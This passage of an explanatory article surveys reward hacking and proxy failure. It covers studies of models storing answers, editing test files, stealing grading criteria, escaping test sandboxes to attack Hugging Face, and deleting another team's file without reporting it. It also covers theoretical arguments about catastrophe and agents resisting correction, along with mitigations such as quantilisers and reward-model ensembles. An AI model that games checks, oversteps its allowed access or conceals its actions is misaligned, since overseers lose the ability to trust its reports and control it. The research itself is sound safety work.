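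OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that separated the effects of the different changes. The explanation is therefore better evidence about why the tests failed than about how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest number in any list, and the unit tests use three lists. A program that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers passes every test but fails on almost every other list. The model could also edit the test file so that any program passes.

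Training reinforces every attempt that passes, including those that cheat. If a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, two might solve it and eight might pass by using stored answers. All ten earn the same reward, so 80% of the reinforced attempts are cheats. On an easy problem with 60 real solutions and the same eight cheats, the share is about 12%. Cheating should therefore increase most on tasks that the model can rarely solve.

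*EvilGenie* (2025) built an environment of programming problems in which agents could easily store answers or edit test files. The researchers tried to detect this cheating with hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited files. The hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks that required several tools. The shortcuts included skipping verification steps and inferring answers from information stored near the task.

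An agent can also look up the solution to a test. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this solution contamination when the agent uses information that would be unavailable in the situation the test is meant to represent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answers online and decoded them. MIRI also cites the evaluator METR, which found that the same model attempted to hack about 80 percent of its runs on an early set of programming tasks, often by trying to steal the grading criteria.

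The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task to reach the goal by an unintended route. All the models tested cheated at least sometimes. *最新安全评估报告*, by the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), gives the rates for five models, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some attempts.

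A configuration error made one AISI task impossible to solve honestly. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests may also learn broader misbehavior. In a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to trick the reward system could also begin to deceive and sabotage, which the training had not aimed to teach.

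Strict instructions against hacking made the sabotage and lying more likely, plausibly because a model rewarded for cheating despite a clear prohibition also learns to disregard prohibitions. If so, what a model learns from cheating depends partly on what it was told beforehand.

The researchers supplied the hints, so the study shows what can follow once a model learns to cheat, but it is weaker evidence about how often models discover cheats on their own. Further Anthropic research from August 2026 again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

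Cheating can also spread between agents without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

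When an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, fewer agents cheated, but 34 percent still did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat later on a different problem with an empty record. Seventy percent did so, compared with 32 percent of agents that had first seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

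Because Vaid controlled what each agent saw, the differences between groups are good evidence that exposure causes cheating. The 33 percent starting rate is harder to interpret, since some agents may have read the statement about visible tests as permission. The experiments cover only cheating on tasks, so they don't show that exposure leads to the deception and sabotage in Anthropic's study.

### A legal model that stopped answering

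In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained a model on a bad proxy. They rewarded Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, for citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, and gave no reward for correctness. The model wrote eight responses to each legal question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers then tested it on 320 new questions from 16 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects such as hearsay and contract clauses.

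| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, among questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers. Accuracy on the questions the model did answer appeared to improve, but that estimate rests on only about 35 responses and has an uncertainty range of 49 to 79 percent. On a smaller set of test questions, the same figure fell from 54 to 20 percent. The model was only slightly better than guessing before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether training damaged its legal reasoning.

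Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to a proxy of this kind. Their proof assumes that a response can contain just as much jargon and as many citations whether or not it gives an answer. But under that assumption, a long response that ends with an answer scores the same as one that doesn't, so the proxy neither penalizes nor favors abstention.

The likely reason was that responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and the instructions asked for the answer at the end. Giving an answer earned nothing, while the reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, so many responses probably ran out of room before they reached an answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate this from a learned tendency to avoid answering,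 and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle the question.

Accuracy on the smaller test set began to decline early, falling from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01. The trained model's citations on this set were also doubtful. All 12 case names the researchers extracted from its responses had a plausible form, but *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times, and *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Only a search of a case database could show which were genuine.

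One of the researchers' warning measures also failed. It was a score meant to detect responses that look lawyerly regardless of correctness, but it depended almost entirely on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished between them. The study used one model, one set of weights and one training run, so its figures are a poor guide to legal AI in general.

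### How common cheating is in late 2026

The broadest current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

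| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order of models with similar scores is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, and models from the same company can differ greatly, as Google's do. AISI likewise found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and concluded that training methods have a substantial influence.

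Gray Swan funds these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that a model is less likely to get a low score because it was trained on them.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. Gray Swan's scenarios involve ordinary work, while METR's 80 percent came from an early set of programming tasks and an older model. Even a low rate can matter when there are many agents or the possible damage is large. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

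Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. It labelled 217 as reward hacking, 45 as test tampering, 328 as sycophancy and 1,566 as agents doing more than the user had asked. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about failures they notice. A program that passes its tests with stored answers may go unnoticed, so the low count is weak evidence that test tampering is rare.

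### Ambiguous instructions and the chess test

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. If a task rewards only winning and a tool is available, it may be reasonable to read the request as allowing the tool. AISI found that models often described their cheating as allowed, and accepts that some of this may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested this objection on OpenAI's Astra model in November, repeating an earlier experiment by Dean Valentine. Hoang told Astra in the prompt that the test would measure its chess ability, and only a win scored. Astra had access to Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than people do. It used Stockfish in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

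Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition requiring the judgements and decisions under test to come from the model's own thinking. The definition did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read it in each of five new runs, never used the engine and lost every game.

Hoang next looked for the smallest change that would work, trying 41 versions of the prompt three times each and then running the five most promising ones ten more times.

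| Change to the prompt | Runs with engine use |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" becomes "your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Five runs are enough to show that the original definition made a difference. If it had made none, there would be a 1 in 53,130 chance that the only five runs without the engine were the five with the definition. Five runs are much weaker evidence of the size of the difference. A model that used the engine 45 percent of the time would still avoid it in all five runs about one time in 20. The follow-up tests make a large effect more credible, especially because Hoang counted only fresh runs, so lucky results in the search could not inflate the final figures,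 though all the results come from one model playing one game.

The result shows that Astra will follow a clear limit even when that means losing the game and the reward. Hoang argues that it also weakens the view that Astra knowingly broke a rule it understood. But the result doesn't show that Astra had misunderstood the first prompt, because the definition may have worked by drawing attention to a rule that was already clear. A person asked to demonstrate their chess ability would normally know to choose their own moves.

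In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long replies that an experimenter can try every phrasing and see which one works, but someone using AI for practical work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intended. This is persuasive about safety, because a system that doesn't do what its user intended can do the same damage whether or not it misunderstood the instructions. It doesn't settle whether the model should be described as cheating.

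The objection is strongest against precise cheating rates. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which included an earlier chess test, also found that small changes in wording had a large effect, and concluded that such evaluations are noisy and easy to game. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is more systematic. It plants known loopholes in computing tasks so that software can detect when a model uses them, and it varies how much the prompt reveals about them.

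Ambiguity cannot explain every case. In the earlier chess and related tests, OpenAI's o3 model often cheated even when the instructions told it not to. AISI also observed models that wrote out reasoning about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

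## Whether stronger systems make the failure catastrophic

Most recorded proxy failures have been minor. The racing boat went in circles, the legal model stopped answering, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A catastrophic failure would have to destroy much of what people value, or continue after they could no longer stop it. People who expect such a failure argue that more capable systems will find more harmful ways to score well, and that people will not correct them in time.

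### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the tendency of a strong optimiser to seek out outcomes that a proxy overrates. Selecting for a high score also selects for error, which is called the regressional effect. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's Curse* applies this effect to options whose estimates vary in reliability.

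In the entry's example, an agent chooses between ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Even with unbiased estimates and no ill will, the agent will pick a harmful action about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate usually comes from the group it knows least about. Searching more options makes this worse because it turns up larger errors.

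One natural remedy is to have the AI treat its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people want, and improve the estimate as it learns. Arbital argues that the designers must still define "what people want", and that the AI will exploit any mistake in the definition. Suppose they define it as whatever human brains want most. A less advanced AI is unsure what that is, so it pays attention when someone shouts "stop". A more advanced one scans a brain, concludes that the answer is heroin, and ignores the shouting because it is no longer uncertain.

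According to the entry, nobody had convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. Later work on the tails of errors, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems on omitted attributes, supplied some of them. As Neth points out in objecting to those theorems, optimising a proxy need not leave people worse off if the omitted values cannot fall far.

### Getting what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects a more gradual loss. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would improve society, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well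 people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year, of which victims report 400. Preventing a quarter of all crimes would cut reports to about 300. Frightening a quarter of those 400 victims into silence would also cut reports to 300, but the city would still have 1,000 crimes. Christiano predicts that automated law enforcement would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but would eventually achieve this by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.

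An objective that counted every crime correctly would still be dangerous. Donald Hobson, in a comment on Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), points out that no sharp line separates running education programmes or reducing lead pollution from rewiring people's brains. All three might prevent crime, but a count of crimes leaves out what makes rewiring brains unacceptable.

Christiano expects people to cope for a while by improving the proxies and banning abuses. As the economy grows more complex, however, people can no longer work out the right corrections by reasoning, so they delegate that job to systems that also learn by trial and error. Those systems need a measurable objective too, so they have the same problem. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for some time.

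The essay also describes a more sudden danger, which is that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would score well because good performance is a way to gain influence. The fault would be in what the systems had learned, not in the proxy, but a society that had already delegated most of its decisions would struggle to recover.

The forecast is an informal argument with no model or data behind it. Whether its gradual version is a catastrophe also depends on how much one values human control, since people could live comfortably in such a world while losing any say over its future.

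### The information a safe proxy must contain

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy published in March 2026, attempts a mathematical version of the argument. It covers objectives that score outcomes, whatever actions led to them, and defines two baselines:

- Contemporary value is the best average result an agent can achieve while knowing nothing about its surroundings or about what people want. A robot with untrained controls falls over and does little harm, so this is roughly the value of the world as it stands.
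- Primordial value is the best average result of competently pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

The researchers have in mind settings where primordial value is close to zero and contemporary value is much higher. They set a safety threshold between the two and call any performance below that threshold catastrophic.

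Theorem 1 gives the least information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true objective if an agent that fully maximises the proxy is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one that does so with a probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D grows with the distance between the threshold and the primordial value. The table shows some results for a threshold of 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1.

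| Primordial value plus half its standard deviation | p | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 kilobytes |
| 0.001 | 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |

A simple case shows why p is in the denominator. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and circumstances the designers cannot foresee will make only one group attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. A safe proxy must therefore give a good outcome the highest score in most of the million groups, and finding each of those outcomes takes some information.

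The paper's main illustration is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent that did nothing would preserve that value, and one that acted at random would do little damage, because getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill. The proxy rewards few outages and code that passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so a skilled agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Both parts of the proxy improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

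Designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* accepts this, but argues that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one blackout is bad would then give no information about whether a second blackout an hour later is bad. In reality, the values of similar outcomes are related, and both people and reward models generalise from one case to similar ones.

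The paper extends the theorem to an extreme form of generalisation, in which outcomes fall into known, independent cells and everything in a cell has the same value. Here p is the chance of reaching a cell rather than a single outcome. The researchers argue that the bound could stay just as large, but they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome instead had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance of reaching a cell would be about one in 1,000 for a cell of 1,000 outcomes and 63 percent for a cell of a million. Broad categories such as "the grid works normally" could therefore shrink the bound enormously.

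The paper's estimate for the coding agent also seems too high, because D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on the length of a full description of one. The paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such descriptions. For comparison, a world in the building game Minecraft with a billion cells and 440 kinds of block takes about 1.1 gigabytes to describe. If a good city needed exactly the right blocks in a million of those cells and the rest did not matter, about 1.1 megabytes would be enough to pick out a good world.

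Models trained on human text may already contain much of this information. Text records what people want, fear and forbid in many situations, and a reward model built from a language model can draw on it. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store two terabytes. The objection therefore depends on the size of the bound, because two terabytes is enough for a safe proxy that needs gigabytes but far too little for one that needs a million terabytes. Even if a model can store the information, the information must also affect the score. Some models that AISI tested reasoned about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, so they had relevant knowledge that did not control their behaviour.

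The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes is independent of human values. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), gives reasons to expect the world to reflect those values. People have shaped it to suit themselves and still do, and they evolved to want things it already contained, such as oxygen. This makes full independence doubtful, but it does not refute the theorem, because an agent might still be able to reach many outcomes that people would hate.

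The November paper also drops primordial value, because that baseline depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which is hard to know. Marklund and colleagues now compare the value of deploying no agent with "orthogonal value", the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a Minecraft world of random blocks. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance falls from the no-agent value towards orthogonal value. If a grid is worth 100 without the agent and 0 in a random state, an agent that reduces its value to 90 has caused a tenth of that fall. A robot that breaks a vase causes only a tiny fraction of it. This scale is clearer, but it does not show how far performance would fall with a capable agent.

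### When a means becomes an end

A small error in a proxy can also make it fail badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies an agent that moves between three states. In the common state it receives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, here 1 in 100. It then reaches a means, which has a reward of −1, and after that a goal, which has a reward of 100 in this example, before returning to the common state. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 5.

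| Behaviour | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps returning to the goal | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays at the means for ever | 5 | −1 |

The agent maximises the proxy by never going on to the goal, which produces the worst possible true reward. This would happen even if the proxy reward for the means were only 1, a hundredth of the reward for the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed amount of the means' value into the proxy, however small, has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

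Such errors can arise when a reward model learns from human choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Common methods treat the choice as evidence of immediate reward, so they can mistake a step toward a goal for the goal itself. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of using it on the way to a key. The researchers also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose patients practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the proxy rewards each short success, and cured patients leave, the therapist could score best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

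The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect their formal definition of the error to be too strict for real reward models. The result shows that a small error in a proxy does not guarantee a small loss. It is weaker evidence of catastrophe, because an agent stuck on a ladder is easy to notice. The researchers agree that a company would fix the therapist, but warn that the repaired therapist might get stuck on a different means.

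### Whether people would correct the objective in time

One early failure is somewhat reassuring because its errors were obvious and did no harm. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and he later used it to plan a diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The March theorem also assumes that designers finalise the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* says that updating the proxy during use should make the task easier.

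Those who expect catastrophe would answer that Dantzig could read the diet plan before eating anything. An agent that acts without approval can do damage before anyone reviews its plan, and the agent in the power-grid example alters the simulator that might have revealed the danger. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that nothing guarantees events will unfold slowly enough for people to react. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano adds that a society that had delegated its work to AI systems equivalent to 100 billion employees would have no other way to get the work done, and that those systems could stop people from reversing the change.

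A sceptic can reply that developers extend an AI's powers in steps and learn what to fix from small failures along the way. Christiano worries that fixing small failures well could prevent the medium-sized ones that would have served as a warning. That is possible, but it makes the forecast of catastrophe hard to test, because the forecast would then be consistent with both frequent small failures and their absence.

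Institutions may also limit the harm. American judges often disregarded risk scores, and courts, regulators and voters can restrain companies whose systems do harm. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like the familiar problem of corporate lobbying against the public interest. But institutions depend on measures too, and a regulator that judges the police by complaints will miss the complaints they suppress. Christiano also expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. The later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes a society that handles AI more competently than expected but still ends up worse off, because the technical problem is harder than expected. It illustrates how competent institutions might not be enough, though Christiano presents the scenario as fairly unlikely.

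### Whether trained systems pursue fixed outcomes

Another objection is that the theorems describe perfect maximisers, which training does not produce. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concedes that such a model is not explicitly optimising an outcome, but does not settle when it might behave as if it were.

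*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a trained model almost never satisfies its objective exactly, because it cannot represent every possible behaviour, it learns from limited data, and training does not find the best parameters. The paper treats each of these errors as a further gap between what designers intend and what the model does, and argues that nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will turn that gap into serious harm. It adds that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so strong optimisation would favour agents that resist correction.

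That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Training may never reach a breaking point, even if nobody knows where that point lies, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can measure the tails its argument depends on. It also cites philosophers who dispute that capable agents would tend to resist correction. Some imperfectly trained systems simply stop working, like the agent that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down.

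Defenders of the argument can answer that developers select for systems that do not get stuck, and that a system can do great harm without exactly maximising anything. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a benchmark. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that trained agents can already pursue a score through many steps and past barriers meant to contain them.

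## Ways to reduce the failure and their limits

Designers can choose a better measure of what they value, optimise it less, have the system treat it as uncertain, or correct it during use. They can also change what a system learns from a measure they know to be flawed.

### Choosing a better measure

The best-documented case of replacing a label comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically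 identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile.

Cost is a plausible stand-in for need because sick people use more care, but it also depends on how much care people manage to get. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed no fault. But at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above that threshold for sicker Black patients below it until no such swap remained. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

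The researchers then trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
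| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group also accounted for about 40 percent more of the illness, but about a quarter less of the spending. An insurer that mainly wanted to forecast its budget would therefore have been right to keep predicting spending.

The researchers also worked with the algorithm's developer on national data covering about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A label that combined cost with health reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

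A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the new label may have some of the same bias as the old one. It also measures who is ill rather than who would benefit from the programme, much as a risk score doesn't measure the effect of bail. The fix was possible because the hospital's records already contained a better measure than the one the algorithm used.

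### Stopping early

If designers have no better measure, they can stop optimising before it does serious damage. Karwowski and colleagues derive a geometric rule for when to stop. Designers must know a limit on the angle between the true reward's direction and the proxy's, but they don't need to know the true reward itself. They add this limit to the angle between the proxy's direction and the direction in which training is moving. While the sum is below 90 degrees, the next step raises every possible true reward that the limit allows. Training stops once the sum passes 90 degrees, because the next step might lower the true reward.

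In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true reward was 3x + 4y and the proxy was x, so the angle between them is 53 degrees. Training first raises x alone, which is exactly the proxy's direction, so the sum is 53 + 0 = 53 degrees. When training reaches the resource limit, it starts lowering y to raise x, which is 45 degrees away from the proxy's direction. The sum is now 53 + 45 = 98 degrees, and the rule stops training at a true reward of 27, the highest point on its path.

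The rule can also stop too soon. Suppose the designers know only that the angle is at most 53 degrees, and the true reward is 4x + 3y, which is 37 degrees from the proxy. Continuing along the limit would have raised the true reward from 29 to 32, but the rule stops at 29 to guard against a true reward 53 degrees from the proxy. Assuming a larger maximum angle makes such missed gains more common, while assuming one that is too small removes the guarantee. Nobody knows the angle for a language model's reward, so the rule is more useful for explaining why early stopping can work than for deciding when to stop.

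### KL budgets

Developers of language models usually limit KL divergence from the starting model, either by adding a penalty or by stopping training when the divergence reaches a chosen value. In experiments with a gold reward model, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore affected the gold score much as early stopping did, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

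Under Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But a budget limits only the average change in behaviour. In Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, accuracy began to fall while the KL divergence was still tiny. A larger budget can allow behaviour that the starting model almost never showed. At a KL divergence of 8, an output that the starting model produced once in a million attempts could appear about 63 percent of the time.

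### Choosing at random among the better options

A quantiliser limits each output separately. Jessica Taylor proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designers choose a baseline, such as the range of actions a person might take, and a fraction q. The system ranks the baseline's actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the baseline's relative probabilities.

Actions in the top fraction q become 1/q times as likely, and all others become impossible. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its baseline level, whatever the proxy leaves out. If ordinary behaviour causes $1 of unmeasured harm on average, a quantiliser that uses the top tenth causes at most $10. A quantiliser that uses the top 3,000th has a KL divergence of 8, like the system above, but it can raise the probability of the once-in-a-million output to only 0.3 percent.

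This protection sacrifices a lot of true value when the proxy is good. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, a random choice from the top 1 percent had an average true value of 2.38, while a choice from the top one in a million had 4.43. Designers also need a baseline that is already safe, and the system is very unlikely to choose an action that people would almost never take, even if it is excellent.

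The bound also weakens over a series of decisions. If a system makes ten choices, each from the top tenth, a harmful sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the baseline. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a baseline for whole plans.

### The Goldilocks theorem

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* also includes a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from a uniform distribution over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. It then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from this starting distribution, where λ is the optimisation pressure.

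By the theorem, some proxy and some positive λ will do better on average than the starting point, however little information the designers can convey about the true reward. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. With no pressure, the agent matches the starting point. A little pressure moves probability towards policies that the proxy favours, which helps if the proxy and the true value tend to rise together among those policies.

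Suppose there are 100 starting policies. Fifty have a value and proxy score of 0, 49 have a value and proxy score of 1, and one has a value of −3 but a proxy score of 2.

| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of the harmful policy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 28% | −0.16 |

The best pressure here is about 1, which brings a modest gain. An agent that knew the true values would always choose a policy worth 1, so even a well-chosen limit on pressure loses much of the possible value.

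The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not that the designers' current proxy is suitable, and it gives no way to find λ or predict the size of the gain. Finding λ by trial and error requires measuring the true value along the way, which the designers were unable to do. A small sample of careful human judgements might be enough to find λ, provided the harm shows up in the sample before it does lasting damage.

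### Reading the objective as evidence

Designers can also have the system treat the stated objective as evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues observe that people write a reward with particular training conditions in mind. The system considers many possible true rewards and gives more weight to those under which the stated reward would have led to good behaviour in training. It then chooses cautiously among plans whose value depends on which of these rewards is the true one.

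The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that crosses a map to reach a target. The designers write a reward for maps with grass and dirt paths, and don't think about lava because the training maps have none. A robot that takes the reward literally may walk through lava in a new map. Under inverse reward design, the robot assigns some probability to lava being harmless and some to its being terrible, because the training maps give no evidence about it. If a detour lowers the reward by 4 and terrible lava would lower it by 100, even a 5 percent chance that lava is terrible makes the detour worthwhile.

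The same caution keeps the robot away from anything new, including things its designers would have liked. The method also needs inputs that distinguish lava from what the robot has seen before, and a list of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward.

Another weakness of inverse reward design is that it assumes the stated reward worked in training. The CoastRunners reward failed in the same game the researchers chose it for. A system that assumed they had chosen well would count the circling boat as evidence that they wanted circling. Inverse reward design therefore helps with conditions that designers did not foresee, but does little about a reward that was wrong from the beginning.

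### Reward-model ensembles

Developers can estimate the uncertainty in a learned reward by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested two cautious ways to combine the scores of models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. One uses the lowest score, and the other uses the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

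The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design but added noise to a quarter of the labels. In best-of-n selection, the cautious scores almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved final performance by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. These results are strong for a method that needs no new human judgements, although training and running several models takes more computation.

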